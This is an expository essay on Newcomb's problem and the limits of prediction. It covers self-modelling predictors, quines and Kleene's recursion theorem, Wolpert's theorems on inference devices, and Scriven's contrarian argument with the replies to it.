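# Whether a Predictor That Works by Simulation Must Model Itself, and When Many Imperfect Simulations Make a Reliable Prediction

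## Predicting a choice by simulating the chooser

A predictor is any physical system that forecasts an event, such as a weather service or a friend who knows what you will order for lunch. The event or agent it forecasts is its target. Some predictors work by simulation, which means they compute the target's states step by step to see what it does. In decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, the standard case of an agent facing a predictor is a puzzle about two boxes.

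The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick put it into print in 1969. An agent stands before a clear box, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a predictor with a good record forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was. (Nozick's original had two opaque boxes, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008); the clear box makes for easier telling and leaves the structure alone.)

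| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers cite the predictor's record, in which people who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million in it and people who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty. Two-boxers reply that the million is already there or not, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case.

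A general theory supports each argument. Evidential decision theory ranks options by the payoff the agent should expect given that it chose them, so it counts what a choice reveals about the forecast. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would cause, and since the choice cannot change the forecast, it recommends two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the most common objection to the causal theory is that two-boxing is the wrong answer here, because one-boxers end up richer. Its defenders answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

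The puzzle reached a wide public through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. For *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave the column over to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, five proposed some form of cheating, and 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. The remaining four held that the predictor cannot exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. While most readers tried to work out what the agent should take, those four and some of the 13 had taken up the question of what kind of thing could do the predicting, which has had much less attention.

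### Three ways to forecast the choice

The most ordinary method is statistical. The predictor sorts people into categories by observable traits, looks up how often people in each category have one-boxed, and forecasts whatever the majority did. Suppose a town has two communities of equal size, and four in five members of one community one-box, while four in five members of the other two-box. A predictor that knows only which community a person belongs to will be right 80 percent of the time, for both one-boxers and two-boxers. It doesn't need to know why the communities differ. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone with enough money who was willing to bend ethical rules could set up a working Newcomb's problem this way today.

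The method's accuracy is limited, though, because as the description of a person becomes more detailed, down to the strengths of single synapses, soon nobody in the records resembles that person closely enough for the records to help. Neal thinks a predictor of human choices cannot reach very high accuracy, say 99.99 percent, unless it simulates the person's thoughts.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) called simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence." To predict his choice, one could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch whether it takes its thousand. Lewis allowed that the replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, provided that its workings correspond to those of the original in the right way.

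Neal describes how the computer version would work. While the person sits in an examination room, the predictor takes very detailed measurements of their brain and body. It then simulates the person's deliberation on a fast computer, finishes before the real deliberation starts, and fills the boxes according to what the simulated person did. The predictor also has to simulate the room, because surroundings affect thoughts. For example, a pencil lead may snap halfway through a calculation, and the interruption may change the decision. Someone also has to seal the room off from everything the simulation leaves out.

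A predictor might also reason about the agent's decision procedure without running it. Suppose the agent is known to follow the rule that if one option pays more than the others in every state of the world, it chooses that option. The predictor can work out from this rule and the payoff table that the agent will two-box, without simulating its deliberation.

This works well for agents with short rules that they apply without error. It works less well for people, who can make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades, as Neal observes of the debate itself. Even so, he expects much of a predictor's skill to come from working out, explicitly or otherwise, which decision method a person will use. In Gardner's column, Nozick pictured the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures our brains while checking a theory of human psychology. This description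 leaves open whether the student runs the theory forward step by step or derives the answer by a shorter route.

The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. Lewis suggested that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same situation, which makes the crudest simulation hard to distinguish from statistics with a sample of one. He was also unsure that any predictive process other than simulation exists ("if such there be"), but that doubt seems too strong, given the agent with the one-line rule. The distinction is still useful because a simulation needs a model detailed enough to run, including whatever in the surroundings affects the outcome, while a table of past frequencies or a proof does not.

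### How good the forecast has to be

Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice made, and suppose that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who one-boxes finds the million with probability R, so the expected payoff given one-boxing is 1,000,000R. An agent who two-boxes finds the million only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − R, and collects the $1,000 regardless. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when

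1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

2,000,000R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005.

When R is 0.9, the two sides are $900,000 and $101,000. They are equal when R is 0.5005, or 5,005 correct forecasts in 10,000, compared with an average of 5,000 from coin flips.

The figure depends on the prizes. In Lewis's general form, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. If the large prize were $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, the threshold would rise to 0.55. Lewis also lets the predictor's accuracy differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, in which case the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold. This can give strange results. Neal imagines a predictor that is right about only 20 percent of one-boxers but 90 percent of two-boxers. The average is 0.55, so at the original prizes the evidential calculation still favours one-boxing, by $200,000 to $101,000,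 even though a one-boxer would find the box empty four times in five. Neal doubts that every supporter of the evidential theory would leave the $1,000 behind in this case.

Causal decision theory doesn't use R, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever prediction was made. Lewis would have taken the thousand however reliable the process was, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry defends the view that even a prediction certain to be right doesn't change the case for two-boxing. So the two theories disagree at these prizes only when accuracy is above 0.5005. That threshold is a poor guide to whether a predictor is any good, since a forecaster who is right 51 times in 100 exceeds it and is still wrong almost half the time.

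Nozick thought people would be tempted to take just one box only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy was 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would respond, and notes that philosophers now commonly set the predictor's accuracy at 90 percent.

R must also be the right probability for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows, and that can be very different from the predictor's average accuracy over many people. Neal illustrates this with a story from the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra is correct 99 percent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the only question Cassandra asked her was whether she was one. Her classmates in the audience scoff at anyone who one-boxes. The student can therefore work out, before choosing,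 that Cassandra must have left the opaque box empty. If she one-boxed anyway, she would not be justified in expecting a million with 99 percent confidence.

Perfect prediction is much harder than prediction that only has to exceed some threshold of accuracy. The physicist George Fredericks, who wrote to Gardner, objected that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that would reach the agent's eyes in time to affect the choice, and that no physical messenger could collect that information without travelling faster than light. Sealing the room would solve part of this problem, if perfect sealing is possible. Copying the person is even harder. Under classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule to any precision and compute what happens next. Neal argues that quantum physics rules this out because of the no-cloning theorem, under which nothing can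 duplicate a quantum state without disturbing the original.

An imperfect copy may be good enough if thinking depends only on coarse features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a real chance of choosing differently from the original, because their decisions depend on small details of memory or timing. He makes an exception for a computer program deliberating in a closed artificial environment, since a predictor could copy it exactly, run the copy on a faster machine and get the choice right every time. To predict a person, a predictor might run an imperfect simulation several times and go with the majority result. Neal has also worked out what the person should do in that case.

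### What it would mean for the predictor to model itself

Noisy measurement and fragile thoughts are problems for any predictor. A predictor that is part of the world it simulates faces a different problem. On Neal's reading of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is part of that world, because it is a physical thing that cannot see the future from outside. It examined the agent and filled one of the boxes the agent is looking at, and the agent may spend most of the deliberation thinking about it. If the predictor has to simulate the agent's surroundings, it may therefore also have to simulate itself.

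Two terms help here. A predictor's world-model is its internal representation of the world, at whatever level of detail. Its self-model is the part of the world-model that represents the predictor. A world-model can be as fine as a simulation of every molecule in a room or as coarse as a table of frequencies, and a self-model can vary just as much. When somebody says that the predictor "must model itself", they could have any of these in mind:

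- The predictor holds a full running copy of itself. Inside the simulation there is a second predictor, which takes its measurements and runs its own simulation, step by step, as the real one does.
- The predictor holds a description of itself. It has its own program or wiring diagram on file, and can look things up there or reason from it, without setting the described machine going.
- The predictor represents only what it outputs. For Newcomb's problem, that could be a single line in the world-model recording that a forecast of one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box and a forecast of two-boxing leaves it empty.

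A running copy has to do everything the original does, whereas a program can be stored without running, and a line about the boxes takes up almost no room. An argument that a predictor cannot contain a running copy of itself might therefore not apply to the other two, and an argument that it can store its own description might not show that it can run one.

Three claims about predictors that simulate the chooser need testing. The first is that no predictor could complete a perfect simulation of a world that contains it, because the simulation would have to include the predictor, the predictor's simulation, the predictor inside that simulation, and so on without end. The second is that this regress never starts, because the predictor needs to model only its effects on the world and can leave out the workings that produce them. The third is that perfection is unnecessary, because averaging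 many imperfect simulations gives dependable forecasts of what agents do.

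## The argument that a perfect world-model must contain the predictor

People who claim that no predictor can complete a perfect simulation of its own world usually give the reason in a sentence or two. The full argument has five steps:

1. A perfect world-model represents everything in the world, in every detail.
2. The predictor is in the world, and its world-model is part of the predictor.
3. So a perfect world-model represents itself in every detail.
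4. One of those details is the model's representation of itself, so the model must represent that representation too, and so on without end.
5. A finite predictor cannot hold or work through an endless series of representations, so it cannot have a perfect world-model.

A shorter version comes from research on embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that an agent that modelled its environment in every detail would have to model itself in every detail. They write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head," since its self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

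This version involves no endless series, since an agent with a self-model as big as itself runs out of room at the first copy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, also give a version that doesn't mention self-models. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. Because Emmy must be smaller than her environment, they infer that she cannot store accurate detailed models of it.

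Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers a computer that simulates its own future. It would seem to have to simulate a copy of itself that is simulating another copy, and so on, which suggests that it could never finish.

So three different arguments are in play:

- **Nesting:** the model must contain a model of itself, which must contain another, without end.
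- **Memory:** the predictor is smaller than the world and has too few states to record it.
- **Time:** a predictor that simulates itself cannot finish before the events it is forecasting.

Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, describe a chain of simulated universes, each running inside the one before. They conclude that if the simulating computer is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same physical laws, it will eventually run out of resources, and every simulation down the chain will halt. This conclusion depends on the computer's size, even though the simulations are nested.

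### Endless nesting

Step 5 assumes that endless levels of representation need endless storage. The standard counterexample is a quine, a program that prints its own complete text.

A quine can look impossible. Suppose the program is an order to print, followed by the text to print in quotation marks. The quoted text has to be the whole program, including the quotation marks and everything between them, so the quotation must contain a quotation of itself, which must contain another. The way out is to quote only part of the program and use the quotation twice. Here is a version in English:

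> Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows the instruction writes the ten quoted words, first without quotation marks and then with them. The result is the whole twenty-word instruction. The quotation contains no further quotation, because the reader can make one by following the unquoted half.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes his proof as, in essence, the construction of a self-reproducing program, long before anyone had built a computer. His second recursion theorem applies to any computable rule t that turns the text of one program into the text of another. For every such rule, there is a program e such that

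e and t(e) compute the same function.

On any input, the programs e and t(e) either give the same output or both run forever. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the quine, a program that prints its own text, from this in one step. If t(x) is the program "print x", then e does whatever "print e" does, which is to print the text of e.

The same step works for predictors. Let t(x) be a forecasting program that stores x as the description of the forecaster. The theorem then gives a program e that behaves exactly like t(e), the forecaster that stores e. So for any forecasting method, some program carries it out with access to a complete description of itself.

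Kleene's technique can even produce real nesting from finite materials. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses it to build a finite set of tile types that simulates itself, which means that large blocks of tiles fit together by the same rules as single tiles. These blocks form still larger blocks that obey the same rules, and so on forever. The tiles have to carry a program that describes the whole tile set, including the program itself. This creates "no chicken-and-egg paradox", because a programmer can write instructions that use the program's text before knowing what the full text will be.

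A diagram shows why the storage stays finite. It has four boxes, labelled "world", "agent", "predictor" and "model". Arrows run from the world to the agent and to the predictor, from the predictor to the model, and from the model back to the world. A reader can follow the arrows round forever, and a tree that showed every route separately would be infinite, but the diagram has only four boxes and four arrows. To find what the model inside the model contains about the agent, the reader goes round the loop again and looks in the same "agent" box.

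Demski and Garrabrant use quining themselves, in an example where an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would lead to. The agent and its universe are both programs a few lines long. The universe's output depends on what the agent does, and the agent reasons about the universe. Quining lets the two programs refer to each other without a regress. The nesting argument therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that only stores a description of itself.

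A quine contains the program's text, which stays the same while the program runs, but not the changing contents of the computer's memory or anything about the rest of the world. It also doesn't show what the program will output on a hard problem. Finding that out requires running the program or reasoning about it.

A predictor that simulates itself must also get a description of itself. In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) use a distinction from John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. A finite system cannot contain itself as a proper part, but it can simulate itself using a "passive" description, one supplied from outside. In general it cannot get that description "actively", by inspecting itself, partly because no general method recovers a machine's rules from its behaviour. A programmer can give a predictor its own source code,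 but no one can supply the equivalent to a person who wants to predict their own decisions.

### Lack of memory

The memory argument is easiest to test on a very small world. Suppose a world consists of 100 bits, 40 of which make up the predictor. The other 60 bits can be in 2⁶⁰ different states, while the predictor can be in only 2⁴⁰. On average, each state of the predictor has to stand for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states of its surroundings, so the predictor cannot record which of these states the surroundings are in.

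This limit comes from the predictor's storage capacity, not from self-reference. A 40-bit memory cannot record an arbitrary 60-bit message, so the predictor would face the same limit if it were outside the world and did not have to model itself.

Now suppose the predictor has 60 bits, numbered 41 to 100, and the outside world has the other 40, numbered 1 to 40. The predictor stores a copy of the outside world in bits 41 to 80 and uses its last 20 bits for a lookup rule (a real program would need more, but a larger world with the same proportions would have room for it). To answer a question about bit 7, it reads the copy in bit 47. To answer a question about bit 73, which is one of its own, it reads bit 73 itself. The predictor can therefore answer correctly about every bit in the world, including its own. Its self-model is a pointer, a short instruction for where to look, so it can be smaller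 than the predictor.

This works only if the predictor makes up more than half of the world. No real predictor is nearly that large, so the memory argument shows that none can keep an exact record of whatever state its surroundings happen to be in.

The pointer is also limited because it gives the predictor access only to its present state. To simulate its future state, the predictor would need a second copy of its 60 bits that it could change step by step while leaving the original alone. That copy and the 40 outside bits would take up 100 bits in a 60-bit machine. Demski and Garrabrant's remark about the agent's head is right about a running copy, but a self-model can take other forms.

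*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) reports a related theorem by the physicist Thomas Breuer. It says that any observer inside a system is unable to distinguish at least two states of the whole system, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. In the small world, each state of the 60-bit predictor is compatible with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) states of the other bits. If the predictor copied its surroundings correctly, its model is exact, but it could be in the same state if the surroundings were different and the copying had gone wrong. It therefore cannot check the copy by looking only at itself.

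The word "arbitrary" matters here too. If the 60 bits around the smaller predictor come in 30 matching pairs, they have only 2³⁰ possible states, and 40 bits can record any of them. Real worlds also have regularities, and Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than its world might still contain the right world-model, knowing the true physics and the initial conditions but able to work out their consequences only very approximately. A short description solves the storage problem, but a predictor that steps through the world's states generally needs enough working space to hold each one.

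### Lack of time

A fast computer can simulate a slow deliberation and finish first, as Neal's predictor does with the person in the examination room. It cannot do the same with its own computation. Suppose that a predictor takes T steps from start to answer, and that before answering it steps through its own computation from start to answer. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and giving the answer takes at least one more. So

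T ≥ T + 1,

which no finite number satisfies. Buying a faster computer doesn't help, because the faster computer is then the one that the predictor has to simulate. Two agents that each simulate the other before acting run into the same trouble.

The predictor might look for a shortcut. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "one box", anyone who reads its code can give the output without counting. Calude and colleagues prove that a predictor cannot always find a shortcut for its own actions. Their argument concerns a universal computer, which can run any program. They count it as a predictor only if it can reproduce any computer's output in less time than that computer takes.

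For any output that the universal computer can produce, there is a fastest program that makes it do so, say in 500 steps. The universal computer is itself one of the computers whose output it must reproduce more quickly, so some other program would have to make it give the same output in fewer than 500 steps. This contradicts the assumption that 500 was the minimum. Calude and colleagues conclude that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, in particular for predicting its own most time-efficient actions.

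This proof is hard to dispute, since nothing can be faster than the fastest program, but it covers less than the word "universal" suggests. It shows that the predictor cannot foresee those of its own actions that it already performs as quickly as possible. It leaves open whether the predictor can foresee actions it performs inefficiently, and whether a predictor can be fast enough to forecast a person who spends an hour thinking about two boxes.

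Wolpert proves a stronger result about complete simulations. He considers a deterministic universe that obeys computable laws and contains a universal computer whose memory can grow as needed. He uses Kleene's theorem to prove that for any future moment, some program will eventually make the computer output the state of the entire universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. Endless nesting doesn't prevent this, and the computer doesn't run out of space because its memory can grow. But he also proves that the computer always finishes after the moment it is simulating.

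To see why, suppose the computer has finished a simulation of noon by noon. At noon, its memory holds a complete description of the universe at noon. Write w for the state of everything outside the computer and n for the contents of its memory. Then n must be a code for both w and n:

n = ⟨w, n⟩.

The code for the pair is longer than n alone, so no finite n is long enough. The nesting argument succeeds in this case because the computer must write out its own state in full and cannot use a pointer. Wolpert considers whether the computer could instead store a short program that generates the endless string. It could, but a computation that expanded the program into the full string would never halt.

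The problem disappears if the computer may finish late. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer takes in the state of its surroundings at the start and then only counts until the chosen moment, so its own state at that moment is easy to write down. It then computes the state of its surroundings at that moment and combines the two. Wolpert grants that this is a mild form of cheating, and he describes a second computer that never sits idle. It computes the state of the universe at a series of moments, but has each state ready only when the next moment has arrived. A predictor must give its forecast before the event, so neither computer predicts the states it computes.

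### What "perfect" would have to mean

The regress argument is sound on some readings of "perfect" and unsound on others.

| What a perfect world-model might be | Can a predictor inside the world have it? |
|---|---|
| A model with every level of self-representation written out separately | No. It would need infinite storage. |
| A model that includes the predictor's complete program | Yes, by Kleene's theorem. |
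| An exact record of everything outside the predictor, whatever state it is in | Only if the predictor has at least half of the world's memory. |
| The true laws and starting conditions | Possibly, if they have a short enough description. |
| A simulation that gives the complete state of the world, predictor included, before that state occurs | No, even with unlimited memory. |

The last row comes closest to what people mean when they say a predictor cannot simulate its own world, and on that reading they are right. A predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to forecast one choice between two options, which is a much smaller task. The three arguments would rule out such a forecast only if the choice depended on the complete state of the world, including every step of the predictor's own computation.

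## Proofs that no predictor can forecast everything in its own world

A predictor can be unable to forecast a choice between two options even if it never has to model itself. For example, a machine could have a slot, a red lamp and a green lamp. Someone feeds in a slip of paper that reads "red" or "green", and a minute later the machine lights the other lamp. The predictor must write on the slip which lamp will light. Whichever color it writes, its prediction will be wrong.

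A contrarian is an agent or device that learns the forecast about itself and does something else. Suppose a predictor writes on a slip which lamp a machine will light, and the machine reads the slip and lights a different lamp. The machine is deterministic, and any bystander who reads the slip can tell which lamp will come on. But the predictor cannot write a correct forecast, even with the complete wiring diagram and a very fast computer. The argument doesn't depend on the regress of models inside models.

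### How the argument developed

The argument came out of a debate about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and held that nothing would be uncertain to it. If determinism is true, it seems someone could in principle have such foresight.

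The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the world could forecast everything in it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his work. Two resemble the nesting and memory arguments, in which a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing or store enough information about itself. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which imply that some mathematical questions are undecidable for a given formal system. Popper suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, which would make its response easy to predict. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted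 that his case was not fully convincing.

In papers from 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay held that a forecast of a choice is true only if it would remain true whether or not the person choosing heard and believed it. No forecast of a human action passes this test, so he concluded that a choice stays "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers find this idea of truth highly implausible. For example, it can be true that a sleeping man won't get up before six, even if saying so aloud would wake him.

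MacKay also claimed that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) objects that adaptive control theory, the mathematics of systems that adjust to feedback, refutes this claim. The lamp machine falsifies every forecast it receives, but many agents don't, and some forecasts remain true when announced.

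The version that later writers argued about comes from Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can make it false, and they had an easy remedy, which was to keep the prediction secret. Scriven wanted a case in which the predictor has no correct prediction to keep secret. In his words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He imagined a person who meets three conditions:

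- The person chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
- The person values proving the predictor wrong by more than the difference between the best option and the worst. For example, if dinner at one restaurant is worth $30 to her, dinner at another is worth $22, and surprising the predictor is worth $10, she will go to the worse restaurant to avoid doing what the predictor expects.
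- The person knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies about the choice before having to choose.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the information correctly implies that the person will take a certain option. The person works out the same implication and takes another option, so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the information must imply either a false prediction or none.

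He argued against the idea that determinism guarantees predictability, but he didn't conclude that determinism is false. Something causes the choice, and in principle a psychologist could explain it exactly afterwards. He also pointed out that the argument applies to computers, since a programmer can easily give a computer the motive and the same information as the predictor.

### How much computing each side needs

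Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966. They agreed with Scriven that the predictor gains nothing by making a forecast and then reversing it. However many times the predictor reverses itself, the contrarian copies the final forecast and does something else. Their objection concerns the amount of computing that the two sides need:

1. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor has enough computing to finish its forecast. Otherwise the case shows only that this predictor was too slow.
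2. The contrarian must have enough computing to finish copying the predictor's calculation. Otherwise it never learns the forecast and cannot defy it.
3. The predictor has to work out what the contrarian's calculation will lead to, so the amount it needs depends on the amount the contrarian does. The amount the contrarian needs depends in the same way on the amount the predictor does.
4. Scriven therefore needs a pair of amounts with which both sides can finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.
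5. They find no reason to accept it, and without it Scriven's conclusion doesn't follow.

A simplified case shows how the premise can fail. Suppose that the predictor has p steps of computing and the contrarian has c, and that each side needs at least one more step than the other has. Both can finish only if

p ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ p + 1,

which together give p ≥ p + 2. No pair of numbers satisfies this. Against a contrarian with 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 finishes its forecast, and the forecast comes true because the contrarian runs out of steps before learning it. A contrarian with 1,002 steps would learn what that predictor was doing and leave it guessing, but a predictor with 1,003 steps would beat that contrarian.

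Real calculations need not follow this rule, but in a deterministic world the premise fails anyway. Suppose the predictor has perfect data and makes no mistakes. If it finishes its calculation, its forecast is true. But if the contrarian also finishes, it makes the forecast false, so they cannot both finish. Lewis and Richardson therefore read Scriven's proof as a refutation of his hidden premise that both can finish.

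They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough computing" is ambiguous. It may mean that for any contrarian there could be a predictor with enough computing to forecast it, and for any predictor there could be a contrarian with enough computing to escape it. Both of these claims are acceptable. It may also mean that one predictor and one contrarian can each have enough computing against the other, which is the claim Scriven needs.

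Scriven could instead suppose that the contrarian can calculate without limit and puts off choosing until it has either copied the forecast or found that the predictor cannot finish. But the predictor could then be unlimited too, and each would calculate about the other forever, so the contrarian would never choose. Lewis and Richardson accept that a contrarian's limit can be arbitrarily high, but they do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

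### A predictor with unlimited computing power

The lamp machine only has to read the slip and doesn't copy anyone's calculation, so the objection about computing time doesn't apply to it. Rummens and Cuypers use a case of this kind. Their predictor receives its task at time t₀ and has to print 0 or 1 at a later time t₁. The agent sees the printout and then chooses 0 or 1 at t₂. Rummens and Cuypers assume that the predictor has unlimited memory, infinitely precise information about the initial state of the world, and the ability to calculate to any accuracy in a finite time.

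Write P for the printed prediction and A for the agent's action. The predictor succeeds if

P = A.

The agent is a contrarian, so

A = not-P.

Together these give P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The fixed time t₁ is important because a predictor that could hold back its printout until the agent had no time to react would be right. Rummens and Cuypers reply that waiting until the last instant makes the idea of prediction rather meaningless.

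Suppose the agent always chooses the opposite of what the predictor prints, and the predictor prints 0 whenever it can find no correct answer. Then anyone, including the predictor, can work out that the agent will choose 1. But if the predictor printed 1, the agent would choose 0. A predictor can therefore have all the information it needs to determine what the agent will do and still be unable to print a correct prediction.

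Rummens and Cuypers explain this by comparing the predictor with an observer outside the world. The laws of nature and the initial state fix both P and A, in this case as 0 and 1. The outside observer makes a separate prediction, P\*, and can set it to 1 without affecting anything, so there are three equations in three unknowns. The predictor inside the world has no separate P\*. Requiring P to equal A adds a third equation to only two unknowns, so the equations are not guaranteed to have a solution.

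Prediction inside the world works whenever the act of predicting has too little effect on the target to matter, which is often the case. When astronomers calculate where Jupiter will be next year, the calculation is a physical process with its own tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but they can safely ignore that pull.

This comparison also shows that Scriven's proof mistakenly equated what a body of information implies with what someone in the world can deduce from it. In a deterministic world, complete information implies what the contrarian will choose, and an outside observer could deduce that choice. According to Rummens and Cuypers, the difficulty arises because a deduction made inside the world is itself an event with effects.

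Rummens and Cuypers claim to have found a single event that no predictor can forecast, however powerful it is, whereas Lewis and Richardson allowed only that every predictor has some contrarian that can escape it. The stronger claim is correct for the printed forecast, but only if the printout reaches the agent. Rummens and Cuypers think that Scriven's case, in which nobody announces anything, has the same structure. But Scriven's contrarian has to calculate the forecast, so the question of who can finish calculating comes up again. They answer that for any predictor with limited speed one can stipulate a faster contrarian, which supports only the weaker claim.

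### Two predictors that forecast each other

Wolpert's proofs need neither an announcement nor a contrary motive. Take two devices that each answer yes or no at the same deadline, and give them these tasks:

Device 1 must output what device 2 outputs.

Device 2 must output the opposite of what device 1 outputs.

If both succeed, device 1's output is the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The table lists every possible pair of answers.

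| Device 1 outputs | Device 2 outputs | Device 1 correct? | Device 2 correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

In each row, exactly one device is correct. Wolpert uses this example in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* to introduce a more general theorem. The theorem holds even if the two devices are physically isolated from each other while they compute, so neither has to receive the other's forecast.

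The general version uses definitions that Wolpert simplified in his 2007 paper. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe that are consistent with the laws of physics. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's initial configuration in each history, including the question its user asks. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The device's target is another function on U, Γ, which has at least two possible values. For example, Γ could be whether the sky at noon is cloudy or clear.

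A device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is some setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In the weather example, the device must have one setup that always correctly answers "will it be cloudy at noon?" and another that always correctly answers "will it be clear at noon?"

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either 1 or −1.

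Distinguishability is necessary, as this case shows. Suppose one switch controls both devices. In its first position, each device must say whether the other is answering yes, and the switch makes their answers match. In its second position, each must say whether the other is answering no, and the switch makes their answers differ. Both devices are then always correct about each other, because the switch never gives them the conflicting pair of tasks.

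Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls this the second Laplace's demon theorem, after the usual name for Laplace's imagined intellect. The first theorem concerns a single device and shows that there is always something it cannot infer. Suppose the demon must answer a question by 11 o'clock. We list every state the universe could be in at 11 if the demon were answering yes, and then make a second list of the states these would lead to at noon. We then ask the demon whether the universe at noon will be in a state that is not on the noon list. If it answers yes, the universe will be in a state on the list. If it answers no, the universe will be in a state off the list, provided that the laws never lead from two different states to the same one. Either answer is wrong, even if somebody gives the demon the correct answer in advance.

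Adding a second demon to handle the questions that Laplace's demon can't answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them, would not remove the limit. Wolpert points out that the two demons and the overseer together count as one device, and that device also has some question it can't answer correctly.

These theorems assume very little. They hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and even for devices that can compute things no ordinary computer can or send signals faster than light. The definitions don't involve time, so the theorems cover memory and observation as well as prediction. A device's answer counts as correct even if it is right by accident. Real predictors must meet further requirements, such as finishing before the event, but these don't exempt them from the theorems.

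The definitions are strict in requiring a device to be right in every history compatible with its setup. To see how much accuracy two predictors lose when they conflict, suppose each device must say either whether the other is answering yes or whether the other is answering no, with a separate coin flip choosing each device's question. Both devices can be right when the flips match, but exactly one is right when they differ. The four equally likely combinations produce eight answers, of which at most six can be correct. Each device could therefore be right 75 percent of the time, far above the 50.05 percent that makes one-boxing worthwhile on the evidential calculation. Alternatively, one could be right every time and the other half the time.

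Wolpert's theorems allow one device to infer all the others, provided that none of the others can infer it. In this sense a universe cannot hold two infallible predictors. Wolpert argues that if a universe can contain a computer and an independent copy of it, the computer cannot reliably predict every system outside itself, because the copy is one of those systems. This limits any computer that people could build, since they could presumably build a second one like it.

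### Failing on some question and failing on a given agent

Even if every predictor fails on something, there may be nothing on which they all fail. Suppose there are ten predictors and ten lamp machines, and each machine reads the slips of a different predictor. Each predictor will fail on the machine that reads its slips. But predictor 4 can forecast machine 3 by simulating predictor 3 and reversing its answer, as long as it doesn't show the result to machine 3. In the same way, each machine can be forecast by the nine predictors whose slips it doesn't read.

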